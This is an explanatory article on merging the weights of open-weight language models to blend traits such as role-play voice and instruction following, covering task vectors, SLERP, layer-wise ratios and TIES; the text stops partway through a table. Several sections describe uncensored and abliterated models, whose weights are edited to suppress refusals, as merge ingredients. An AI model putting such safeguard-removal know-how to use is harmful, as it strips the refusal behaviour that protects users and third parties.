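# Blending the personalities of open-weight language models by merging their weights

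## What is merged, and what the parent models must share

Model merging combines the numerical parameters, or weights, of two or more trained neural networks into one new network without further training. Companies and researchers mostly use it to combine skills, such as coding and fluency in a second language, while a large hobbyist community uses it to combine personalities. Hobbyists merge a model that plays fictional roles vividly with one that seldom refuses a request and one that follows instructions reliably, hoping the new model will have all three habits. The models that go into a merge, called its parents, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter their weights. Most come from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish models.

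### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A language model is a long calculation that predicts what comes next in a text. It passes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives using large grids of stored numbers. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to Model Merging for LLMs* calls these grids weight matrices. The stored numbers are the weights, or parameters, and a model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion of them. A checkpoint is a saved file of all the weights at one point in training.

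A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of general text, which is the expensive part. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as question-and-answer pairs or chapters of novels, and usually changes each weight only slightly. Everyone who fine-tunes the same model starts with the same billions of weights and ends with slightly different ones, and merging works on those differences.

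Two fine-tuned models can also be combined without merging their weights. One way is to run both and pool their predictions for each next word, which is called an ensemble. An ensemble needs the memory and computing power of two models, whereas a merged model needs no more than one of its parents, as Song and Zheng (2026) note in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Another way is to pool the two sets of training examples and fine-tune once on the mixture. Training can then resolve conflicts between the two sets, but this requires having both, and hobbyists who download a finished model often have neither the data nor the hardware. Merging requires only the weights, and the most widely used tool for it, Arcee AI's *mergekit*, can run on an ordinary processor or on a graphics card with as little as 8 GB of memory.

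During training, every adjustment to the weights is based on some example of what the model should produce. The drawback of a basic merge is that it uses no such examples, so the maker has to run the blended weights to find out whether they work.

### What people take from each parent

Developers train an instruct model to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, and usually to refuse some requests. People who make merges use it because it reliably keeps to the question and ends its replies where it should, but they also get its polite assistant's manner and its refusals. A role-play model is fine-tuned on fiction or on conversations between characters. It supplies the voice, including narration and a tendency to stay in character.

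Uncensored models, which rarely refuse requests, are made in two ways. Some are fine-tuned on conversations that contain no refusals, and these also pick up the style of those conversations. Others are abliterated, meaning their weights are edited to suppress the internal signal that produces refusals. Abliteration uses no new writing samples, so it suits people who want an instruct model's abilities and manner without its refusals. CY1232's *Mistral-Nemo-12B-CY* merges an abliterated copy of the French company Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo instruct model with magnum-v4-12b, a creative-writing fine-tune. The recipe on Hugging Face's *NemoMix Unleashed 12B heretic* page instead merges the official Nemo instruct model with four community fine-tunes.

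Some merges are meant to remove unwanted habits. According to OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, the creator of MythoMist 7B merged a suite of models to reduce the use of "anticipation", "ministrations" and other words that role-play data written by ChatGPT had made tiresome. Some models exist only as ingredients. In *MergeFuel*, Undi publishes models for other people to merge or train further, after testing only that they run.

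Some merges combine many models, each with a small share. One model card (the page that documents a model) on Hugging Face gives the recipe for a merge of twelve models plus a base. The maker grouped them under comment lines: 20% for "Personality & Pretuning", 30% for "Additional Features & Uncensored Weights" and 50% for the "Model Base". Samantha-mistral-7b, a conversational companion model in the personality group, has a share of 6.67%.

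These percentages are multipliers applied to weights, not measured shares of the finished model's behaviour. A checkpoint doesn't store personality separately, so merging in 6.67% of samantha-mistral-7b also adds the same fraction of everything else its fine-tuning changed. The six parents in the "uncensored" group likewise contribute their prose habits.

Evaluating a merged model requires separate checks of its tone, compliance and coherence. Tone covers vocabulary, formality, warmth, length and the persona that the replies suggest. Compliance is whether the model does what the user asks or declines, and it is usually measured by the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of prompts that the model declines to answer. Coherence means that sentences parse, characters keep their names, replies address the question and the model stops when it has finished. A merged model can have the intended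 tone and still mix up who is speaking. It can also have a refusal rate of zero because it answers every prompt with nonsense, so the refusal rate alone is a poor measure of compliance.

### The task vector

To reason about what a parent contributes, it helps to separate what fine-tuning changed from what was there before. The common ancestor is the model from which all the parents were fine-tuned. Write $\theta_0$ for its weights and $\theta_A$ for those of one parent. The parent's task vector is

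$$\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0,$$

with the subtraction done separately for every weight. If a particular weight is 0.50 in the ancestor and 0.53 in the role-play model, the task vector has +0.03 in that position. A merge can then add several parents' task vectors to the ancestor, each multiplied by a scaling coefficient α that makes its influence larger or smaller.

The definition also covers abliterated models. If the ancestor is the plain pre-trained model, the task vector of an abliterated instruct model combines all the changes from the developer's instruction training with the later edit that removed refusals. Adding that vector to a role-play merge therefore adds the assistant training as well as the edit. Subtracting the original instruct model from the abliterated one, instead of subtracting the pre-trained model, isolates the edit.

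Interference is the loss that occurs when task vectors change the same weights in incompatible ways. NVIDIA illustrates the overlap with a sports field 100 yards long, on which training for summarisation changes the weights between the 10- and 30-yard lines, training for mathematics those between 70 and 80, and training for summarisation in French those between 25 and 35. NVIDIA acknowledges that this picture is oversimplified, but such overlap does occur. Parents chosen for their personalities are probably prone to interference, since an instruct model and a role-play model have both been trained on how a reply should sound.

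### Why the parents need a common ancestor

The subtraction only makes sense if the two sets of weights line up, which requires the same architecture: the same kinds of layer, in the same number, with matrices of the same dimensions. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one fail at this first step even if the same company made both. (Stacking whole layers copied from different parents relaxes the requirement on number, though the layers still have to fit together.)

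Models with identical shapes can still merge badly. For example, two small networks might each have two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two internal units. In network A, the first unit copies $x$, the second copies $y$, and the output is the first minus the second. In network B, the first unit copies $y$, the second copies $x$, and the output is the second minus the first. Both networks compute $x - y$. Averaging their weights makes each unit compute $(x+y)/2$. The output weights, which are +1 and −1 in A and −1 and +1 in B, average to zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

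In real networks too, the $n$ units of a layer can be put in any of $n!$ orders without changing what the network computes, so $D$ such layers have $(n!)^D$ equivalent arrangements. Networks trained separately from scratch end up with unrelated arrangements, and Song and Zheng give this as the reason why averaging them typically ruins them. Fine-tuning from the same model avoids the problem because each unit keeps roughly the role it acquired in the original training.

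Song and Zheng also describe the matter geometrically. The loss is the number that training reduces, a measure of how badly a model predicts. Imagine moving in a straight line from one parent's weights to the other's and recording the loss along the way. If it never rises appreciably above the loss of the worse parent, the two have what researchers call linear mode connectivity, and they lie in the same "basin". Distance matters here. For a loss whose curvature nowhere exceeds some number $K$, the midpoint obeys

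$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

so halving the distance between the parents cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter. A hobbyist has no practical way to find $K$ for a model of several billion parameters, and the inequality explains why close relatives merge well without predicting how any given pair will fare. It also concerns prediction error alone. A midpoint with an excellent loss might still have a personality that nobody wanted.

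*Model Merging* (2026) treats merging arbitrary models as infeasible, so its experiments use 27 models that all descend from Mistral 7B. Some methods reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, but models fine-tuned from the same ancestor don't need this step.

Sharing a base model lets the parents be merged without breaking the result, but it doesn't ensure that the merge is an improvement. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, and merged them in groups of two to twelve. The fine-tunes had varied and sometimes conflicting purposes, much like the parents in a hobbyist's merge. Simply adding task vectors beat the base model once enough parents were included, but generally by less than 1% averaged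 over sixteen benchmarks. The benchmarks cover abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, so the result is little evidence of how merging affects tone.

### Checks before merging

Layer shapes are the easiest to check because each model's published configuration file gives the number of layers and their dimensions. CY1232's recipe, for instance, uses layers 0 to 40 from both parents.

Differences in vocabulary cause more trouble. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens and gives each a number, and the model has a row of weights (an embedding) for every token. Fine-tuners often add their own tokens, typically to mark the start and end of a speaker's turn. Suppose two fine-tuners each add one token to the same original vocabulary, and the new row marks the end of a turn in one model but is blank padding in the other. The matrices have identical shapes, so the merge runs without an error,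 but that row of the merged model is an average of two unrelated embeddings.

In mergekit, the user can choose the base model's tokenizer, one parent's tokenizer, or a union of them all. With a union, the program fills in the rows missing from each parent's vocabulary matrices before blending. It uses the base model's row if there is one, otherwise the row from the only parent that has the token, or an average if several parents have it. An older version of Arcee AI's instructions describes a cruder default, in which the program copied the base model's tokenizer and cut every vocabulary matrix down to the size of the smallest in the merge.

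The wrong choice of tokenizer shows up quickly. In *Token leak*, Varkoyote reports that the first message from a newly published merge ended with the stray word "user". Further attempts ended with "assistant" or with the user's own name and a colon. The maker, redrix, replied that the fault lay in taking the tokenizer from one parent, Mag-Mell, instead of building a union, and promised to redo both that merge and another that had the same mistake. The labels probably appeared because the merged model and its tokenizer didn't match on the marker that comes before the next speaker's label. The chat program normally stops at that marker, but with a mismatch it carries on and prints the label. As a stopgap, redrix suggested setting the chat program to cut the text off at such labels. This failure of coherence has nothing to do with whether the parents' personalities were compatible.

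Other merges have had similar faults. Featherless' *RicardoEstep/AuroSlayerEtherealKrixUnslopMellRPMaxDARKNESS-12B* page describes a blend of three uncensored role-play models whose output becomes messy when certain triggers appear. The blend's creator advises people not to use it until the tokenizer is fixed. A discussion on Hugging Face attributes another failure to the tokenizer file mergekit wrote, which was apparently not in the format expected by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. The suggested fix was to copy in a file known to work.

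The chat template also needs checking, because parents may have learned different ones. The template is the layout that turns a conversation into a single string of text, with markers around each turn. On its automatic setting, mergekit picks the template most common among the parents, regardless of their shares of the blend, so it can choose one used by three minor parents over the one used by the dominant parent. Naphula used the automatic setting for *Slimaki-Tavern-24B-v1.3*, an uncensored role-play merge, and tells users to try either of two templates.

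### Parents that are themselves merges

The last check is on ancestry, which can be hard to trace. Hugging Face lets a publisher tag a model with the one it came from, but Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models there name a parent. Where records exist, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced some lines of descent through nearly 40 generations in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

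Naphula's model, for example, was made in two stages. The first merged two models, and the second merged the result with an earlier Slimaki model. Finding the common ancestor requires following every branch back. A model can also enter a merge more than once. OpenRouter lists Toppy M 7B and Zephyr 7B beta among MythoMist's parents, but Toppy M is a merge that already contains Zephyr, so Zephyr's real share is larger than its listed one. OpenRouter also lists Nous Capybara 34B, which could not fit into a 7-billion-parameter merge. Presumably it means the 7B version, which is in Toppy M.

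The "base model" in a recipe can be the parents' common ancestor or one of the parents, which is another source of confusion. For NemoMix Unleashed, it is the original Nemo model, the common ancestor. In CY1232's recipe, it is the abliterated parent, because the recipe uses SLERP, which blends two models along an arc and needs one of them as the starting point.

In the twelve-parent merge the base is SniffyOtter-7B-Novel-Writing-NSFW, itself a fine-tune, although seven of the twelve parents have Mistral in their names. Whatever SniffyOtter's own fine-tuning changed, most of the other parents presumably lack, and the subtraction records that lack as a change in the opposite direction. Under plain addition this would do no harm: the listed shares sum to one, and the arithmetic reduces to an ordinary weighted average with SniffyOtter at 12.5%. But the maker chose DARE-TIES, a method that also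 drops changes at random and discards those whose sign is in the minority. Parents that agree only in not being SniffyOtter can win that vote, and the merge then undoes more of the base than its maker intended. (At least two of the twelve, to judge by names ending in "6-merged" and containing "slerp", are merges already.)

### How the practice grew

Researchers were averaging checkpoints from a single training run by 2018. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues extended the idea to separately fine-tuned models in *Model Soups*. At the end of that year, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*.

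Hobbyists took up merging in 2023, once capable open-weight models were available to fine-tune. That year's merges included MythoMax, a blend of role-play and general-purpose fine-tunes, and Goliath, a much deeper model built by stacking layers from two parents. The code repository for mergekit, a merging tool, dates from 21 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The following January, McQuade and Goddard (2024) announced in *Arcee AI and mergekit unite* that Arcee AI was backing the project. Two months later, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) presented it to researchers in *Arcee's MergeKit* as a way to pool the strengths of models that each do one task. Arcee AI says mergekit has been used to merge thousands of models.

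Hugging Face (2026) hosts more than two million public models of all kinds. Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million of them in 2025 and found merges considerably rarer than fine-tunes or compressed copies. Merges are concentrated among language models, where Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common as in computer vision. Merged language models also had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, counting downloads of their descendants, but their parents' popularity may explain this as well as merging does.

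*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored language models on Hugging Face, with new arrivals rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. A September 2026 count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 repositories tied to the removal of safeguards, of which 547, or about 4%, were merges. Two thirds of the repositories were compressed copies of other models. Excluding those and a few datasets, merges make up nearly 14% of the remaining 4,018. The search relied largely on keywords and the output of known producers, so it probably missed role-play merges that seldom refuse requests but aren't labeled as uncensored.

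## Averaging the weights of two models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. For two parents A and B and a ratio $t$ between 0 and 1, every weight of the merged model is

$$\theta = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B.$$

This is a linear merge. If a weight is 0.53 in a role-play model and 0.48 in an instruct model, it becomes 0.505 at $t = 0.5$. Mergekit users enter a number for each parent instead of setting $t$. By default, the program rescales those numbers to sum to one, according to Arcee's older instructions. Entering 2 and 1 therefore gives the parents shares of two thirds and one third.

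Many hobbyists use SLERP instead. The name is short for spherical linear interpolation, which Ken Shoemake introduced in 1985 for animating rotations. SLERP treats each tensor (a single grid or list of weights, such as one weight matrix) as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the tensor has numbers. It then moves from one parent's arrow to the other's along an arc. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), a paper on a model that sorts search results, gives the formula as

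$$\theta=c_A\,\theta_A+c_B\,\theta_B,\qquad c_A=\frac{\sin(\Omega-t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega},\qquad c_B=\frac{\sin t\Omega}{\sin\Omega},$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the two arrows. In mergekit, $t=0$ returns the parent named as the base model and $t=1$ returns the other.

Two "models" with two weights each, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), illustrate the difference. Both have length 1, and the angle between them is 90 degrees. Their linear midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), which has length $\sqrt{0.25+0.25}\approx 0.707$. SLERP multiplies each model by $\sin 45^\circ/\sin 90^\circ \approx 0.707$, so its midpoint is (0.707, 0.707), which has length 1. The linear midpoint is shorter because the straight line from A to B passes inside the circle on which both lie, whereas SLERP follows the circle.

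Both midpoints point in the same direction, halfway between the parents. Away from the middle, the methods differ only in how far they have turned from A towards B at a given $t$. At $t=0.25$, the linear blend has turned 18.4 degrees and SLERP 22.5. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) makes this point about embeddings, not model weights. A linear blend rescaled to length 1 passes through exactly the same directions as SLERP, and in the paper's searches over two sets of captioned photographs, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

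The main remaining argument for SLERP concerns length. Song and Zheng list avoiding shrinkage as its advantage over linear averaging, and the *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Portuguese-language models, justifies using SLERP by the geometry of the sphere.

### Why the arc is almost straight

For two arrows of length 1, the linear midpoint has length $\cos(\Omega/2)$, so everything depends on the angle. Fine-tunes of one ancestor are nowhere near 90 degrees apart. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, a study of refusals in two fine-tunes of Google's small Gemma model, found a cosine similarity to the ancestor above 0.99987 in every layer. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.)

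A cosine of 0.99987 means an angle of about 0.9 degrees. The linear midpoint of two vectors at that angle is about 0.003% too short, and SLERP corrects this by using coefficients of 0.50002 instead of 0.5.

This figure compares each fine-tune with the ancestor, but two parents can be further from each other than either is from the ancestor. In the worst case, where fine-tuning moved them in opposite directions, the angle doubles to about 1.85 degrees and the shortfall rises to 0.013%, which is still negligible. The three SLERP recipes described below save their weights in bfloat16, where neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8%, so rounding would remove nearly all of the correction.

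SLERP usually makes no correction, because mergekit falls back to the linear formula when the cosine between the two weight vectors is above 0.9995, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 1.8 degrees. SLERP divides by $\sin\Omega$, which approaches zero as the vectors line up, making the calculation numerically unstable. FusionBench's *merge llm* documentation gives the same default threshold for another merging program. A hobbyist who selects SLERP for two closely related models may well get a linear merge. To drop below the threshold, the parents have to differ by about 3% of the length of the weight vectors, which long or aggressive fine-tuning might achieve.

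In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) merged 240 pairs of 7-billion-parameter models in equal shares, all descended from the same model. On benchmarks, the linear merge scored best in 96 cases, SLERP in 88, and TIES, a method that resolves conflicts between task vectors, in 56. The split of 96 to 88 is about what chance would produce if linear merging and SLERP made practically the same model.

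Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters. Bolton and colleagues also trained a program to pick the method for each merge. It closed 65.0% of the gap between a specialist and models trained for other tasks, while the best single method closed 41.8%. But TIES was among the program's options, so this result doesn't show that linear merging and SLERP differ enough to matter. The study used tasks such as coding and mathematics, and it didn't measure tone.

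SLERP can merge only two models at a time. *Querit-Reranker* works around this limit by blending the first two checkpoints, then blending the result with the third, and so on. For three equal shares, the ratios are $t=1/2$ and then $t=1/3$. Linear merging with these ratios gives exactly a third of each model, whatever the order. The order can change the result with SLERP, although for closely related models the change has to be about as small as the length correction.

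### What an even average does to each parent

The formula for a linear merge looks as if it mixes two whole models. Most of what it mixes is the ancestor, which both parents contain. Writing each parent as the ancestor plus its task vector gives

$$\tfrac12(\theta_0+\tau_A)+\tfrac12(\theta_0+\tau_B)=\theta_0+\tfrac12\tau_A+\tfrac12\tau_B.$$

The merged model's weights equal the ancestor's weights plus half of each parent's changes. Suppose the weight from the first example was 0.50 in the ancestor, and that role-play training raised it by 0.03 while instruction training lowered it by 0.02. The merge adds half of each change, +0.015 and −0.01, which again gives 0.505.

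At other ratios the strengths are $1-t$ and $t$. These sum to one, so strengthening one parent's character weakens the other's, and no value of $t$ keeps both at full strength. A network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so at half strength a habit such as narrating in the third person might appear half as often, nearly always or not at all.

Averaging does not dilute changes that the parents share. Suppose both role-play models started from the same instruct model, and write $s$ for the changes made by its instruction training. The task vectors are then $s+a$ and $s+b$, and their average is $s+\tfrac12a+\tfrac12b$. The average keeps the instruction training in full but halves $a$ and $b$, the changes that made each role-play model distinctive. This may be partly why a blend of two vivid characters can sound more like an ordinary assistant than either of them.

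Length matters more for the task vectors than for the whole weights. The two task vectors that Choudhary and colleagues compared had a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they were almost at a right angle, much like the toy pair. If two such vectors are equally long, their average is 29% shorter than either, and SLERP on the whole weights does not correct this. Arcee AI lists a variant called NuSLERP that can interpolate the task vectors instead. For two task vectors at a right angle, this raises each parent's strength from 0.5 to 0.707, though a user could get the same effect by choosing larger scaling coefficients. In *NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges*, anjohn0077 used a version for several parents to make four blends of specialist models.

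### Different ratios in different places

The ratio doesn't have to be the same throughout the model. Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes the numbers at each position separately. (Recipes often label the feed-forward part "mlp".) A maker can set one ratio per layer, one per type of tensor, or one for every tensor. In tensor number $i$ the merged weights are

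$$\theta_i=\theta_{0,i}+(1-t_i)\,\tau_{A,i}+t_i\,\tau_{B,i},$$

so each parent's strength now depends on the place in the network.

*BlockMerge Gradient*, a script by the hobbyist Gryphe, saves users from typing in hundreds of ratios. It takes a short list of ratios, each giving the second model's share, and fills in the values between them to make what hobbyists call a gradient. For a model with 24 tensors, the list 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 produces a blend that starts with the second model alone, is even around the twelfth tensor and ends with the first model alone. The list 0.9, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 starts with 90% of the second model, fades it out over the first third, and leaves the rest of the first model unchanged. Mergekit adopted the idea from this script, as Arcee acknowledges, and lets users give separate lists for attention and feed-forward tensors.

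### MythoMax

MythoMax, Gryphe's best-known merge, takes this approach about as far as it can go. It is a 13-billion-parameter model descended from Meta's Llama 2, and dates on Hugging Face show that Gryphe had published it by 11 August 2023. Its two parent models were themselves merges.

The first is Gryphe's own MythoLogic-L2. It combines Hermes, Chronos and Airoboros in almost equal parts, with gradients that vary each model's share across the layers. According to the model's Hugging Face page, Gryphe included Airoboros for its grasp of complex instructions. Gryphe wanted a model that understands both instructions and complex character cards, which are written descriptions of the character a model plays in role-play.

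The second parent is Huginn. Its maker, The-Face-Of-Goonery, lists Hermes, Beluga, Airoboros, Chronos and LimaRP among its ingredients and describes it as a general-purpose model with the prose and creativity of models geared toward writing.

Gryphe first merged this pair as MythoMix. The theory was that each layer consists of several tensors with specific functions, so a merge can assign different functions to different parents. Gryphe used MythoLogic-L2's "robust understanding" as the input and Huginn's "extensive writing capability" as the output. Input and output could mean the early and late layers, or the tensors within each layer that read information in and write it back out. Gryphe's description mentions both tensor types and gradients, which doesn't make the meaning entirely clear, but Gryphe promised more details later.

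MythoMix has 360 separate ratios and MythoMax has 363. The architecture probably explains the difference. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has 40 layers of nine tensors each, 360 in total, and three tensors outside the layers: the token embeddings at the front, and a normalisation step and an output matrix at the end. Gryphe reports that the main change in MythoMax was a larger share of Huginn in the single tensors at the front and end, and judged that this made the model more coherent.

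Gryphe wrote that MythoMix seemed to excel at both understanding and writing, "confirming my theory". The result doesn't confirm the theory, because a plain 50/50 average of the same parents might have done as well, or a merge with Huginn at the input and MythoLogic-L2 at the output. Gryphe published neither comparison. The parents also have three ingredients in common (assuming both makers used similar versions), and any changes the parents share remain in the merge whatever the ratios.

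MythoMix averages 56.3 and Huginn 54.9 on the six benchmarks with published scores for both models. The largest difference is in school mathematics, where MythoMix scores 9.9% and Huginn 4.3%. These benchmarks test ability, so the scores can't show whether MythoMix's prose came from Huginn.

By December 2023 Gryphe had a tool, *MergeMonster*, that relied on measurement instead of a theory of what each tensor does. It starts from one model and tries blending in another, one layer at a time and at several ratios. The user supplies lists of unwanted and wanted phrases, and the program keeps a blend only if it improves a combined score of their probabilities. In a sample log, one accepted change to the third of 32 layers lowers the score from 0.38319 to 0.38261.

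Gryphe used the tool to make several models, some starting from MythoMax, with goals such as reducing overused ChatGPT-style phrases or making a well-written role-play paragraph more likely. This tests each layer's ratio against something like tone, but a phrase list captures only a small part of a character, and the overall score can improve while the scores for some phrases get worse. The program tests each change on a model that includes the changes already accepted, so the final ratios depend partly on the order of the trials.

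### Alternating ratios and a character confined to the middle

Other makers split the parents by tensor type. ABX-AI's *Infinite-Laymons-7B* is a SLERP merge of two role-play models, LemonadeRP and Infinitely-Laydiculous, for storytelling and "more original conversations". From the first layer to the last, LemonadeRP's share moves through these values, with gradual changes in between:

| Part of the layer | First layer | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
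|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 70% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Feed-forward | 30% | 70% | 40% | 80% | 50% |

In each column the two shares sum to 100%, so where one parent supplies more of the attention weights, the other supplies more of the feed-forward weights. Averaged over the layers, LemonadeRP supplies about 42.5% of the attention weights and 57.5% of the feed-forward weights. ABX-AI gives no reason for the pattern. Neither parent's share falls below 20% anywhere, so the blend isn't very far from an even average.

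*Roci Maxx*, another role-play merge, uses a more extreme version that many recipes share. The second parent's share of the attention weights rises from 0 to 100% through the model, though not steadily, while its share of the feed-forward weights falls from 100% to 0. The first layer therefore combines the first parent's attention weights with the second parent's feed-forward weights. Makers sometimes choose such numbers with little thought. Both of Roci Maxx's parents belong to the 40-layer Mistral Nemo family, yet the recipe takes only the first 32 layers, which, taken literally, cuts off the last eight. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model has 32 layers, so the maker probably copied the template from a recipe for one.

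Red-Rosie-12B, which Featherless dates to 14 May 2026, has a much clearer design. In *Red Rosie 12B*, ewald1976 describes it as a SLERP merge of Rocinante-X, a role-play model, with Tankie-DPE, a model trained towards Marxist-Leninist ideology. Layers 0 to 12 and 28 to 40 come entirely from Rocinante-X. The 16 layers between them are 20% Tankie-DPE, which averages 8% over the whole stack. ewald1976 reasons that untouched early layers keep the embeddings coherent and untouched late layers protect output quality, while the middle layers add a hint of the second character to the model's "deeper reasoning".

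This is a neat experiment because the second character would be easy to recognise. Asking Red-Rosie and plain Rocinante-X the same political questions should show whether 20% Tankie in the middle layers has any effect, and further merges with the same 20% in the early or late layers would show whether the position matters. ewald1976 reports no such comparison and warns that the model's behaviour is untested. The page displays a line attributed to Red-Rosie about what capitalism has made of it and what the revolution must make of it. Without the prompt, or Rocinante-X's answer to the same prompt, we can't tell whether the merge produced that line or the user asked for it. The protective part of the theory is also unproven. Since both parents appear to descend from Mistral Nemo, 20% Tankie in every layer might have been just as coherent.

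### Evidence on where to put each parent

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of how any of the three layouts (MythoMax's input and output, the alternating pattern, or Red-Rosie's confined middle) affects a model's character. Researchers have tested uneven ratios, but they have nearly always measured how well the merged model performs tasks.

Their results don't agree on a best place. In *Expert Merging* (2025), an algorithm learned the ratios for three models and gave late layers larger shares than early ones, for both attention and feed-forward tensors. *RegMean++* (2025), a study of image classifiers, found that merging only the middle or deep layers preserved over 90% of the performance of a full merge. Merging the middle layers worked better than merging the last ones, and merging feed-forward tensors worked better than merging attention tensors. In Rage and colleagues' tests,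 separate ratios for attention, feed-forward and embedding tensors improved task results over more than 50 SLERP merges. Song and Zheng report that layer-by-layer SLERP retains abilities better than uniform linear averaging, but their comparison changes both the ratios and the formula. The ratios are the more likely cause, since the two formulas differ little for closely related models.

The nearest evidence about character comes from an experiment that didn't involve merging. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, studied six traits, including humour, flattery and helplessness, in two instruct models. They recorded the signals inside each model as it answered with a prompt asking for the trait and again with a neutral prompt, and used the average difference as the pattern for that trait. They then added the pattern to the output of each attention and feed-forward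 part in turn, to see where it would bring out the trait without the special prompt.

In each model, adding the pattern to attention outputs increased the trait substantially at only one layer: layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (layer 19 for the habit of making things up). Adding it to feed-forward outputs had little effect. If merges worked the same way, the merge ratio at one attention layer could matter more than hundreds of other ratios. Scaled to a 40-layer model, the Llama result falls inside Red-Rosie's middle section and the Qwen result falls at its upper edge. This mildly supports ewald1976's design and gives less support to the idea that style enters at the output.

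But the personas in this experiment came from prompts, and the models could already play them. Tankie's politics came from fine-tuning, which can change every layer, including the feed-forward parts. The layer where a temporary signal switches on a persona may not be the layer where training stored it.

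## Adding and subtracting the changes made by fine-tuning

An average can't keep two parents at full strength, because their shares have to sum to one. Task arithmetic removes that limit. It starts from the common ancestor and adds each parent's task vector, multiplied by a scaling coefficient of its own:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2 + \dots + \alpha_K\tau_K.$$

With two parents and both coefficients at 0.5, the merged model is the even average of the parents. With both at 1, it contains the full changes from both parents' fine-tuning.

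### Coefficients below one, above one and below zero

If a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor and 0.53 in a role-play model, a coefficient of 1 gives 0.53. When the role-play model is the only parent, the merge then reproduces it. A coefficient of 0.5 gives 0.515, a milder version of the change, and 1.5 gives 0.545, which is further than role-play training took the weight. Makers go above 1 to exaggerate a parent's habits, but training never tested the resulting weights, so the merged model may be a caricature or fail to write proper sentences. A negative coefficient moves the weight away from the parent's value, so −1 gives 0.47.

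Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tested subtraction on toxicity, a trait close to tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of its outputs that a classifier judged toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered its share from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect, so the drop in toxicity came from the direction of the change and not from disturbing the weights. Other researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to personality traits.

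Subtraction removes everything the fine-tuning added, wanted or not. It is more selective to measure the changes from a later starting point, as when subtracting the original instruct model from its abliterated version. Ilharco and colleagues did something similar with a model trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They added the difference between a model trained on the text of Yelp reviews and one trained on the text of Amazon reviews, which made the classifier better at classifying Yelp reviews. The gain was between 0.1 and 1.9 percentage points across three model sizes and both directions of transfer.

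Merged models lose more accuracy as more vectors are added together. In the same paper, image classifiers made by adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best classifier made from all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors were mostly close to right angles to each other, which keeps the losses small, but they still make conflicting changes to many individual weights.

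### What interference looks like

Suppose fine-tuning changed four weights by these amounts, far larger than real changes so that the arithmetic is easy to follow:

$$A = (0.9,\ -0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.5), \qquad B = (-0.25,\ -0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1).$$

Their plain average is (0.325, −0.45, 0.15, 0.3). On the first weight, the parents' changes have opposite signs, and the average keeps about a third of A's change and reverses the direction of B's. On the fourth, the changes have the same sign, but averaging still shrinks A's change from 0.5 to 0.3 because B's is small.

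*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) measures both effects with one number, the variance between parents. For each weight, this is the average of the squares of the parents' changes minus the square of their average change. It is 0.331 for the first weight, 0.04 for the fourth and 0.0225 for the second, where the parents roughly agree. The paper separates cancellation, where parents make comparable changes with opposite signs, from changes that only one parent made. A maker may want to keep the second kind, since a weight that only role-play training changed might hold part of the role-play model's style.

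### TIES

TIES stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and it carries out those three steps in order.

First, it trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes regardless of sign and setting the others to zero. If a maker keeps half the changes in each, A becomes (0.9, −0.6, 0, 0) and B becomes (−0.25, −0.3, 0, 0).

Next, it chooses a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining values. The sum is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 for the first weight, so its sign is positive, and −0.9 for the second, so its sign is negative. The other two weights have nothing left to add.

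Finally, it averages only the changes that have the winning sign. A's 0.9 stands alone on the first weight. Both parents agree on the second, which becomes (−0.6 − 0.3)/2 = −0.45. The results compare as follows:

| | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
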